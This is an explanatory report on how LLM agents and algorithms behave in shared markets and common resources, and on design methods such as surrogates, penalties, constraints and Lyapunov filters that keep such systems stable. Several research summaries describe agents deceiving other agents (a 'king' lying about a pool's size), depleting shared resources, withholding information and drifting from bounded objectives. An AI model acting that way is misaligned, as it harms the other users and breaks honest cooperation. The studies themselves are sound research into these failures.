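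### Where the experiments conflict

Copies of one model disagreed in the ECB game, while Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies acted alike. Ross and colleagues told their models what the asset was worth, but the copies in the ECB game, playing fund investors, had to guess what the others would do. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes much of the variation between runs that divided the fund investors.

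The Federal Reserve result is compatible with both. A model that relies on its own information acts independently only if that information differs from everyone else's, and two banks that buy the same news feed may each regard it as their own research.

Other experiments give less reason to think that LLM traders are rational. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied a market made up entirely of AI traders and found pronounced behavioural tendencies consistent with those of human investors. The AI traders also acted on their expectations more directly than human investors do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed six agents in a simulated market for 50 periods and found that different LLMs behaved very differently. It suggests that earlier experiments may have looked calm because their agents were too similar.

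None of the simulated markets described in detail above could have reproduced the worst minutes of the flash crash, when buyers disappeared. Ross and colleagues included a dealer who always offered to buy and sell within a fixed 0.5% spread. In the main version of the ECB game, investors who redeemed always received their full payment. The ECB researchers also never mixed Q-learning and LLM investors in the same fund, although a real market might. Ross and colleagues accept that features of real markets, such as linked assets and traders who adapt, could strengthen or weaken their results. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how often real markets would have these problems or how large the losses would be.

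That also depends on how much trading such systems do. In the market with false comments, the damage grew with the LLMs' share of traders. The ECB summary attributes 60 to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. It gives no separate figure for LLM agents, but reports that small investors increasingly ask LLMs for financial advice and predicts that agents needing little supervision will spread soon. Even an exact count of those agents would miss some of the risk, because the market also receives similar orders when many people ask the same chatbot whether to sell and then place the orders themselves.

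## Do AI agents that share a limited resource preserve it?

AI agents can degrade a resource they share, such as a website or a pool of computing time. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which crawlers collecting LLM training data competed to download material from small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some offline.

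Unlike a crawler, an LLM agent can read a description of the resource, work out the effects of overuse and negotiate with the other users. In 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues simulated reinforcement-learning agents sharing a resource, and researchers have since run similar simulations with LLM agents.

### The GovSim experiments

Piatti and colleagues simulate the five-user pool in GovSim. All five users are copies of one LLM, and the arithmetic is the same whether they share a fishery, a pasture or a river.

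The researchers explain the rules to each agent without encouraging it to be generous or greedy. Each month, the five agents choose their harvests privately, then see how much each one took and can discuss it freely before the remaining stock doubles. The discussion can therefore affect only later harvests.

Each model played 15 runs, five with each resource, and a run survived if the resource lasted all 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with eight surviving runs and an average harvest of 66 units per agent, compared with 120 under a steady sustainable quota. Claude 3 Opus had seven surviving runs and GPT-4 Turbo had six. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison had none. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results, including the advantage of larger models.

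The successful groups were also fragile. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The resource survived in only five of 15 runs. In one of those five, the other agents talked the newcomer into taking less.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

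Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents didn't foresee the combined effect of their harvests. They therefore added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable limit, with a warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where *universalization* means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. On average, groups then survived four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units.

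The added sentence raises a moral question, but it also gives the agents the limit, so an agent that couldn't calculate it no longer has to. All five agents see the same figure, which gives them an obvious quota to agree on. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it is weak evidence that moral reasoning made the difference.

Discussion helped too. Without it, groups of the four most successful models overused the resource by 22%. When the researchers posed the harvest decision as a separate test question, with no group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. In the discussions, agents mostly exchanged information and negotiated limits. Only about 1% of what they said involved excuses or punishment, although the theory of repeated games relies on the threat of retaliation to explain why selfish players cooperate.

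### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies when agents start to take too much. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of a user who has a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using their own surplus, the four together need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and, like the fish stock in Clark's model, regrows fastest when half full. Agents can also contribute their surplus to the reserve or cut flexible demand. The ordinary grid covers any remaining shortage, at a cost.

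The researchers instructed each agent only to keep its own service going. They told the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask them to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and they did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

In the main experiment, only the speed of regrowth varied. When the reserve could replace up to 13.75 kWh a round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it at or above half full in every run. They did almost as well when it could replace exactly the 11 kWh they needed. When it could replace only 9.17 kWh, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. The abundant condition is a control that shows the instructions alone did not make the agents empty the reserve.

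The overuse hurt the agents themselves. In the harshest condition, more than 93% of the electricity they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run.

The collapse was avoidable despite the shortage. The researchers calculated that a planner acting for all four users would have preserved the reserve by limiting use, as would four selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.90, selfish users would have left the reserve on average 58% below the half-full level, about the same as the Grok agents did. The calculation covered only plans that use fixed fractions every round, and the comparison doesn't reveal a discount factor inside the models. But it does show that a selfish objective alone doesn't explain the collapse.

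### From four agents to hundreds

Asking an LLM for every move becomes expensive in a large group. Willis and colleagues instead asked each of three models to describe a strategy and then turn it into a computer program. Half of the requests were for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the user. The researchers then put the programs into groups of 4 to 256.

In one resource game, each user takes either a restrained harvest or twice that amount. If one of four users takes double from a full stock, the next round starts with 16% less. If one of 64 does so, the stock falls by only 0.8%, so that user doubles its harvest and loses almost nothing from the smaller stock.

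Not all of the models' group-minded programs worked well in large groups. When 64 users all ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's programs, their total was only halfway between the worst and best possible. Similar groups running programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 people who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. When they played in groups of four, 56% ended up with group-minded programs, and total payoffs reached 91% of the range. In groups of 64, only 19% ended up with group-minded programs, and total payoffs reached 15% of the range.

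The researchers think small groups do better because some happen to contain only restrained users, who then earn more and attract imitators. If half of all users are restrained, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely restrained. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in a billion billion. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of changing products, so real users may be slower to switch.

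### When one agent can take the rest

The agents in these experiments had equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one of four agents an advantage. The four share a pool of 120 units that doubles after each harvest, up to a cap of 120. Three of them can take at most 30 units each. The fourth is either a "boss", which has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took, or a "king", which also moves last but can take everything that is left. In another version, the king tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

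The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds. Each figure comes from only five runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
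| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | 47 | 23 | 13 |

Equal agents did much better under Borah's rules than in GovSim, partly because those rules reward restraint immediately. An agent earns 1 point by taking 3 units, but if it leaves them in the pool, every agent, including itself, earns 0.75 points.

The GPT-4o-mini king took 96% of what it found, and the pool collapsed in the first round. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round, then a large share. That timing is sensible for a king who knows when the game ends, so the pool's survival for 12 rounds doesn't mean the king would have left anything for a thirteenth.

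### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets agents in a GovSim fishery make enforceable rules. An agent can propose a law as a short computer program, which might cap catches, fine overfishing, share out savings or expel a member. The system tests the program on a copy of the fishery, and the agents vote on it. If a majority approves the law, it runs automatically in every later round, even if the agents no longer support it.

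Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if its catch plus savings fall short. Rehm counted a run as a success if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Eight models each played five runs in every condition.

When the lake could yield 50 units a round, well above the 35 the group needed, law-making raised the number of successes from 21 to 30 out of 40. The improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons, so it is promising but uncertain.

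In a harsher version, the lake's capacity gradually shrank until it could yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. No group succeeded without laws, and only one succeeded with them. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but across all the fisheries they passed 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose test report named the agent to be expelled.

To find out why, Rehm put one expulsion law to repeated votes and varied when it took effect. The law received 8% approval when the expulsion was immediate, which meant the report named the victim, and 55% when it was delayed until a future crisis. A gap remained when voters saw the program's full code, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion.

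Two changes raised the number of successes in the harsh version from one to 11. With extended reasoning, the agents proposed and passed more expulsions, and every success involved expelling someone. With a treasury of 100 units, they mostly shared out the savings, and ten groups kept all five members. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote produced six successes, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

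### Why do the resources collapse?

An agent may overuse a shared resource because it fails to work out how much will be left. It may also understand the consequences and take too much anyway, or be willing to hold back but fail to coordinate with the others. Any of these causes can deplete the resource, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their energy experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

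Piatti and colleagues found that models better at calculating a sustainable harvest also survived longer. But those models may be better at many other things, including negotiation, so the correlation doesn't establish that better calculation caused the longer survival.

The evidence that coordination matters is better. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of prompting GovSim agents that had the same information. The total harvest was 207 units when each agent predicted what the others would do and responded to that, and 400 when each agent worked out a division of labour from the situation and took the part that matched its role. Better understanding could still explain part of the gain, because the second prompt also draws attention to the fact that whatever one agent takes is lost to the rest.

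The experiment that most clearly separates inability to cooperate from unwillingness did not involve a depletable resource. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the researchers told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group.

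The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, the o3 agents reached 95%, so they could ask for information and complete the tasks. When a program made all the requests and the agents only answered them, they reached 15%. The main problem was therefore that they didn't share. Small payments for sharing helped models with this problem, while step-by-step instructions helped those that struggled with the tasks.

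The o3-mini result fits this explanation less well. These agents answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but the group's performance fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests. Automating the requests may have changed how the agents behaved.

Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on a shared stock. It would give some agents a correct forecast of the stock and others a guarantee that everyone else will hold back. If agents given both still took too much, the cause would be something other than poor foresight or fear of being exploited.

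### Do talking and greater ability help?

Communication helps only if agents do what they agree to do. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents working together, found that communication alone did not improve coordination. The agents failed to keep their commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. With an enforceable catch limit, like those in Rehm's fishery, agents don't have to trust each other's promises, but they first have to vote for the limit. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a looser system in which LLM agents vote on norms written in ordinary language and use their own judgement about punishment.

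More capable models don't reliably do better. Larger models did better in GovSim, and extended reasoning helped in Rehm's harsh fishery. But in the energy experiment, greater reasoning effort reduced the average shortfall from 46% to 10% for Gemini and made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. GPT-4o preserved Borah's pool under a king, while GPT-5 never did. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between eight models' general ability and their group performance.

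A plausible explanation is that an agent needs some ability to calculate a sustainable harvest, but ability beyond that doesn't determine whether it will leave anything for the others. Many of the models in the 2026 experiments were small and cheap, so the most capable models might behave differently.

### How the simulations differ from real resources

The games last only 12 to 24 rounds. In GovSim, groups of GPT-4o agents had a 53% chance of surviving 12 months, which is equivalent to a collapse risk of about 5% a month. If that risk stayed constant, fewer than 1% of groups would last 100 months. The risk might fall once a group settled on a quota, but a 12-month game can't show this.

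Most groups also consisted of identical models. On a real network, agents from different companies would serve different customers, and some might have instructions like those of GovSim's greedy newcomer.

The agents' behaviour also depends on wording that a real deployment might not include. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded one another. Agents given friendly relations generally preserved the resource better than those given hostile ones, but only some models did better with friendly relations than with no description. Even calling the relations neutral changed the results.

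The researchers usually told the agents how the resource regrows, which few real users know precisely. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people took more when they were uncertain about the size of a resource. Their own agents drained the reserve even though they were told its current level and expected inflow every round.

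## How can stability be written into an algorithm's objective or constraints?

The energy agents had no instruction to preserve their reserve. A designer can include this goal in the quantity an algorithm maximises, or enforce it by restricting the actions the algorithm may take. The methods require the designer to know different things about the system, so they fail in different ways when that knowledge is wrong.

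### Predicting a later outcome from early measurements

Suppose a video site wants its subscribers to stay for at least a year but has to judge each change after two weeks. It can search old records for early signs of staying and combine them into a prediction. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define this prediction as the average later outcome Y among people with the same early measurements S and the same background X:

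μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The site estimates μ from the old records and then calculates it for everyone in a new A/B test. The difference between the two groups' averages is the predicted long-term effect. Suppose that in the old records, each extra weekly visit goes with a chance of staying that is 4 percentage points higher, and each extra saved video with one that is 6 points higher. If a change adds 0.5 visits and removes 0.2 saves, the predicted effect is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 6, or 0.8 percentage points.

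Athey and colleagues tried this on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records from four places. They hid the later outcomes in Riverside and hid who had received the training in the other three places. Their estimate from the first six quarters of data came close to the programme's true nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

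The prediction is valid under three conditions:

- Chance decides who gets the new version, or the analysis allows for everything else that does.
- *Surrogacy*: among people with the same S and X, knowing who got the new version says nothing more about Y. The change must therefore affect the later outcome only in ways that the early measurements capture.
- *Comparability*: the relation between S and Y is the same in the old records as in the new test.

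Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Athey and colleagues point out that these data can't test it, because the old records don't cover the new version and the new test has no later outcomes yet.

Hidden differences between people can also violate it. Suppose the new version sends daily reminders. Someone who visits five times a week without reminders probably likes the site, while someone who needs reminders to visit five times may not. Their early measurements are identical, but the second person is more likely to cancel, so the index overestimates the reminders' effect on retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even if the change affects retention only through visits. At worst, engagement rises while retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *The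 Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for data with hidden causes of this kind.

A deployed algorithm also keeps acting after the two weeks end. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) therefore extends surrogacy to every period, requiring the intermediate measurements to capture everything through which earlier treatment affects later outcomes.

In practice, companies often do well with a simpler measure, the early value of the outcome itself. For example, they can use daily users in the first week as a guide to daily users after six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who found this measure hard to beat. They also thought that short-term gains rarely turn into long-term losses. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision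 after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

Two months may be too short to reveal the damage, though. Facebook removed most of its content-quality rules for a random group of users. The group was more active than other users by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. The workshop participants said such reversals are more common in three cases: changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing tests. These cases probably matter most to an operator worried about stability.

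### How optimising a surrogate can break it

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) observes that surrogacy and comparability both require the relation between early and late outcomes to stay the same. An algorithm that maximises the early outcome may change that relation. In the video site's old records, people saved clips they were looking forward to watching. An algorithm rewarded for saves could learn to recommend clips that are too long to watch now. People would save these clips and never return to them, so saves would rise without increasing retention.

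This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises several causes from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Optimisation may select for measurement errors, or move into a range where the old relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The intervention may change that relation, and people may adapt to the measure, as creators would if they learned that saves bring traffic.

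Measurement errors alone often do limited harm. Suppose a company tests 1,000 variants of its algorithm, and the true effects and the errors follow bell curves of the same width. The highest measured score will be about 4.6 standard deviations of the true effects above average. About half of that will be real, so the company will overestimate its gain but still choose a good variant.

Suppose that one of the 1,000 has a flaw that adds 20 to its measured score and drives people away. The company will almost certainly choose that one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) generalises this distinction. If the gap between measure and goal follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme gaps are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so searching harder makes things worse.

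A designer can reduce this risk by limiting how far a variant may push the early measurements beyond the range seen in past long-term tests, and by re-estimating the index from new long-term tests. Few platforms have enough of these tests to do this. According to Sigerson and colleagues' summary, when Pandora, a music service, compared estimates from ordinary records with a 21-month experiment on advertising, some of the estimates had the wrong sign.

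### Charging for damage

A designer can penalise present harm without predicting the long-term outcome. This requires only a measure of the harm and a weight, λ, for each unit of it. The objective becomes the payoff minus λ times the harm.

Suppose a myopic taker has the pool of 100 units to itself. Each unit it takes adds 1 to its objective, and the designer subtracts λ for each unit by which the stock left after the harvest falls below 50.

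If the taker is charged 0.9 for each unit taken beyond 50, taking everything earns 100 − 45 = 55 and stopping at 50 earns 50, so the taker empties the pool. At a charge of 1.1, taking everything earns 100 − 55 = 45, so the taker stops at 50. The switch is abrupt and happens when the charge passes 1, the price of one unit of the catch. A charge of 1.1 therefore protects the pool only until that price rises by more than 10%.

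Small errors in the charge matter less if its rate rises with the shortfall. Suppose the taker pays 0.05 times the square of the shortfall. The cost of one more unit reaches 1 when the shortfall is 10, so the taker leaves 40. The pool grows back to 80, and the taker takes 40 in every later round. If the price rises by 20%, the taker leaves 38 and takes 38 a round. However, the taker always overuses the pool slightly under this charge.

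To set the charge correctly, the designer has to know what a unit in the pool is worth. Below 50 units, each unit left becomes two in the next round, so an owner with a discount factor of 0.9 would value it at 1.8. Hardly any operator knows the equivalent figure for an audience, which would be the harm done by one more irritating notification, measured in the same units as today's clicks.

### Setting a limit

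With a hard constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable state of the system and doesn't have to assign it a value in the objective. For example, the terminal condition "leave at least 50 units" applies however much the catch is worth.

A limit can still be out of date. Suppose the pool's growth slows, so that each round the remaining stock grows by half instead of doubling. A taker that leaves 50 units then finds 75 and harvests 25 a round, when it could have harvested 33 by leaving 67. The outdated floor reduces the harvest by a quarter, but the pool survives. A fixed quota of 50 units would have emptied it in the third round.

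The floor depends on an accurate count of the stock. If the sensor reads 20% too high, the harvest settles at about 36 units a round instead of 50. If it reads 50% too high, a full pool of 100 units is measured as 150, so the taker harvests 100 to leave 50 and empties the pool. The designer also needs a rule for a pool that is already below the floor. If an accident reduces it to 40 units, no harvest satisfies the constraint, and the taker should wait.

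Most algorithms face chance events and long sequences of choices. Researchers describe such problems as *Markov decision processes*, which list the possible states, the actions, the payoffs and the probability of each next state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost cₜ for each round and a limit d on the total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

If the process is small and its probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy. For larger problems, programmers usually turn the limit back into a charge and let the charge adjust itself. The algorithm learns to maximise payoff minus λ times cost, measures the resulting cost C, and updates

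λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is the step size. The charge, or *multiplier*, rises while the algorithm exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. The designer sets d and doesn't have to guess λ.

*Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same conversion to decide whom to treat. Maximising one reward subject to a minimum for the other leads to a rule under which a person is treated if the short-term effect plus λ times the long-term effect is at least zero. For example, a reminder might lead Ana to make two more visits this month and one fewer later, and Ben to make one more this month and three fewer later. With λ = 1, the site would remind Ana but not Ben. The minimum can also be set for the short-term reward. Wu and colleagues give the example of job training that raises later earnings but lowers income at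 first, possibly by more than some people can bear.

A self-adjusting charge reaches the right level only after the taker has broken the limit. If it starts at 0.5 in a real pool, the taker empties the pool in the first round, before the charge can rise. The charge therefore has to be adjusted in a simulation first, or start at a level that is almost certainly too high.

The charge, λ, may also never settle. Imagine a simulated pool that refills after each trial, with the constraint that the average stock left is at least 50. The taker's score falls by λ for each unit of shortfall and rises by λ for each unit of surplus. λ starts at 0.9, with a step size of 0.004. At first, a unit taken adds more to the score than a unit left, so the taker removes everything, and the shortfall of 50 raises λ to 1.1. Now a unit left adds more, so the taker removes nothing, and the surplus of 50 lowers λ to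 0.9 again. The cycle repeats forever, even though every reward and penalty in the example is linear. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) warns that multipliers can become unstable in non-convex problems, which include most of those involving large neural networks.

### What a good average can hide

The taker in the simulated pool obeys its constraint by leaving 50 units on average, but it empties the pool in every second trial. A limit on an expected cost permits the same kind of failure. For example, a policy that destroys one pool in twenty meets a limit of 0.05 expected collapses per pool.

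*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that designers should not treat active constraints as weighted terms in a single loss. If the algorithm must never cross a limit, the designer has to remove the forbidden actions, because under any finite penalty the algorithm can still choose them when the gain is large enough.

Long-run averages hide bad stretches as well as bad trials. *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that should run 90% of the time and spend the other 10% on maintenance. If maintenance is scheduled at random, with a one-in-ten chance each day, the machine meets the target in the long run, but only 39% of ten-day periods contain exactly one day of maintenance.

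A machine that never has two maintenance days in a row can raise this to 43%, the most possible without memory of earlier days. A machine that counts nine running days and then stops gets every period right. Klaška and colleagues describe a strategy that gets 74% of periods right with less memory than counting all nine days needs.

Finding the best strategy of this kind is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Klaška and colleagues instead search for good strategies by gradual improvement, rewarding regular timing as well as the right average. An efficient algorithm does exist for a related problem, *window mean-payoff*, which requires the average payoff to reach a threshold within a fixed-length window that slides along the whole run. Klaška and colleagues cite 2019 work on this problem by Bordais, Guha and Raskin.

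The right window length depends on how fast the system can fail. A ten-day window suits a machine that tolerates a week of neglect. But a single round can destroy the pool, so its window has to be one round long, which makes the constraint a floor on each round again.

### Steering towards a target for the month

Some goals need only be met by a deadline. A music service may want local artists to receive half of all plays this month and not mind which half. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, treat this as a control problem. Each time a user arrives, the program ranks items for that user, and by the final step T the rankings should add up to a target τ. The objective is

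Σ u(aₜ) − φ · max(0, τ − s_T)

where u(aₜ) is the immediate value of ranking aₜ, s_T is the total progress towards the target, and φ is the charge for each missing unit.

One of their controllers compares progress with an even schedule and, when the service is behind, adds a bonus to the relevance score of every item that would help. The bonus is proportional to the shortfall. Suppose the target is 300 plays of local artists in ten days. After four days, the service should have had 120 plays but has had only 90. With a gain of 0.01 per missing play, each local song gets a bonus of 0.3, so a local song with a relevance of 0.5 ranks above a non-local song with 0.7. The bonus shrinks as the service catches up, and it can never exceed φ.

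An even schedule wastes engagement if demand varies. For example, a television guide might have to put a late-night channel at the top for 12 hours out of 24. The channel's relevance is 0.2 by day and 0.8 at night, while its best rival's is 0.9 by day and 0.85 at night. Promoting the channel every other hour loses 4.5 points of relevance in total, while promoting it only at night loses 0.6. Another of the controllers uses past data to forecast how much progress will come later, so it can delay the promotion until night.

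Brantley and colleagues tested the controllers on recorded data from a Chinese video app and from television viewers. As the penalty for missing a target rose, all of them reduced the shortfall almost to zero. A simple controller that treated every request as the last lost a lot of ranking quality in doing so, which the researchers used as a stand-in for engagement. The even-schedule and forecasting controllers did substantially better overall. They performed about equally on the video data, but the forecasting controller did better on the television data, where viewing depends on the time of day. The paper shows the losses in graphs and gives no percentages. Because the losses were measured on recorded data, they don't show how many clicks a live service would lose by adopting a target.

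The method assumes that the program can accurately predict how each ranking will affect progress towards the target. Whoever sets the target must still make the hardest judgement, which is how high it should be. For example, a controller can give local artists half of all plays even if nobody knows whether that is enough to keep them making music.

### Certifying every step

An algorithm can meet a monthly target and still cause irreparable damage along the way. Control engineers can check each action before the machine carries it out, using a *Lyapunov function* to measure how far the system is from a desired state. The function, introduced by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892, is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers it by at least a fixed proportion, the system returns to the desired state.

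For the pool, let D be 100 minus the stock. Every round must at least halve D. Since the stock left after each harvest doubles, the taker may harvest at most 50 − 0.75D. This limit restores the pool without anyone having to plan the recovery. For example, if an accident leaves 80 units, D is 20 and the limit is 35. The pool then grows to 90, then 95, and the permitted harvest rises back towards 50.

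A *barrier function* instead keeps the system inside a safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and the rule limits how much of the remaining margin the algorithm may use up in a step. Suppose the pool should never start a round with fewer than 60 units, and the taker may use up at most half of the margin above 60 each round. From a pool of 100 units, a myopic taker takes the maximum of 60, then 45, then 37.5. The pool falls to 80, 70 and 65 and continues towards 60, where it yields only 30 a round. It stays within bounds but never returns to full. The two functions therefore correspond to the two requirements in the power engineers' definition of stability, and a designer who wants to meet both requirements needs both functions.

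Engineers often install such a check as a filter. The main algorithm proposes an action, and a small program replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The main algorithm can be as complicated as the operator likes, since only the filter has to be correct.

The filter must predict the next state for every action it considers. If the pool's growth has dropped to 1.5, the first harvest of 60 uses up the whole margin, and the next takes the pool down to 45. Requiring the rule to hold at the lowest plausible growth rate would prevent this, but harvests would be smaller in good times. Engineers have equations for a power grid that make such predictions reliable over short periods. Nobody has comparable equations for an audience's patience, and a certificate based on a guessed model would apply only to that model.

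### Objectives with an upper limit

All these methods restrain an algorithm that would otherwise keep trying to increase its payoff. A *bounded objective* removes the incentive to do so by making the payoff stop rising at some point. A thermostat works this way, as does an animal regulating its own temperature, a process biologists call *homeostasis*.

If each of five users needs 8 units a round and gains nothing from a ninth, together they take 40 from the full pool, which then refills. They don't have to measure the stock or trust one another. But with a growth factor of 1.5, even this modest need would empty the pool in the fifth round, much as the energy agents drained their slow-growing reserve.

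Writing a bounded objective into an LLM's instructions may not be enough to produce bounded behaviour. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on several simple tasks, running each model ten times per task for 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep a fluctuating quantity near 100. It earned a point for each unit it added, but if the quantity was more than 10 away from 100, it lost ten points for each unit of that distance. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

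With two such quantities, both models sometimes let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly but then added more and more. At step 99 it added 325 units to a quantity that was already more than 10,000 above its target. This earned 325 points and lost about 110,000. The model received these scores after every step.

Another task had two goals with diminishing returns and ten units of effort to divide between them at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the same goal from step 11 to the end. The last ten units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 on the neglected goal. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not remove the problem.

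The models could also be too cautious. In one run of a task that involved harvesting a renewable stock, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock stayed at its maximum, although 5 units a step was sustainable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, tended to take too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or reverted to a habit of maximising, but the tests don't separate these explanations. The paper presents selected runs without overall failure rates, and both models were small ones from 2024, so it isn't evidence of how often current models would fail. A conventional optimiser that calculated the same scores would never have added the 325 units, whereas an LLM agent reads its objective as text and may stop acting on it after forty good steps. This weakness, which the other methods don't share, is a reason to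 put a filter or a hard limit outside the model.

### Choosing when the system is poorly understood

A designer who knows little about a system should first consider whether damage to it can be undone. If a site can restore the old version and its users will forgive the mistake, a rough penalty is a reasonable start, because the designer will correct it after the next test. If the loss is permanent, a limit on the state of the system is usually safer. In the pool example, a floor based on the wrong growth rate reduced the harvest by a quarter, while a charge slightly too low led to the loss of the whole pool.

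The limit should apply to something the operator can count. For example, a platform that can't measure trust can count the people who still allow notifications or the creators who still reach a minimum audience. A safety margin also helps. Raising the pool's floor from 50 to 60 reduces the harvest from 50 to 40 a round if the stock doubles, but increases it from 25 to 30 if the stock grows only by a factor of 1.5. The margin is therefore harder to justify for a designer who is confident that the stock will double than for one who isn't.

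Complicated predictions are least useful when operators understand little about what they are predicting. Sigerson and colleagues' participants distrusted elaborate indices, partly because nobody could explain why an index had changed. They preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records. Even a simple surrogate, such as the early value of the outcome itself, can perform badly for a new product or a radical change, which is when an operator knows least. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. An operator that can't wait for one can give the change to a small group, keep another group on the old version for a year or more, and expand slowly while the limit protects against the worst outcome.

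None of this determines how much each algorithm may take when several draw on one resource. If five algorithms each see a full pool of 100 units and each follows the rule to leave 50, they request 250 units in total.

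## How do the rules of a shared network or market keep self-interested algorithms stable?

The five algorithms could avoid requesting 250 units if they all followed a rule for sharing the pool. Each could keep its objective of getting as much as possible, as long as it cut back when the pool showed signs of strain. Most of the Internet has worked this way since the late 1980s. Grid operators and stock exchanges have written their own rules, with mixed results.

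### How the Internet recovered from collapse

Computers send data over the Internet in small blocks called packets. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, hold them in a queue when a link is busy and discard them when the queue is full. The receiver acknowledges each packet, and the sender resends any that are not acknowledged in time.

Resending an unacknowledged packet makes sense for each sender, but when queues are long, acknowledgements arrive late, and senders resend packets that are still waiting in a queue. The copies make the queues longer, which delays more acknowledgements. Eventually the links carry mostly duplicates and very little new data gets through, a state called *congestion collapse*.

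Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* describes the first of a series of these collapses. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A 1,000-character message that had taken a quarter of a second to send now took more than three minutes.

Jacobson and Mike Karels traced part of the trouble to TCP, the software that decides when a computer sends its packets. Their remedy, published in 1988, changed the senders but not the routers. A sender now starts slowly and allows for varying delays when deciding when to resend a packet. It treats a lost packet as a sign that the link is full and halves the amount of data it has in transit. When no packets are lost, it adds about one packet per round trip.

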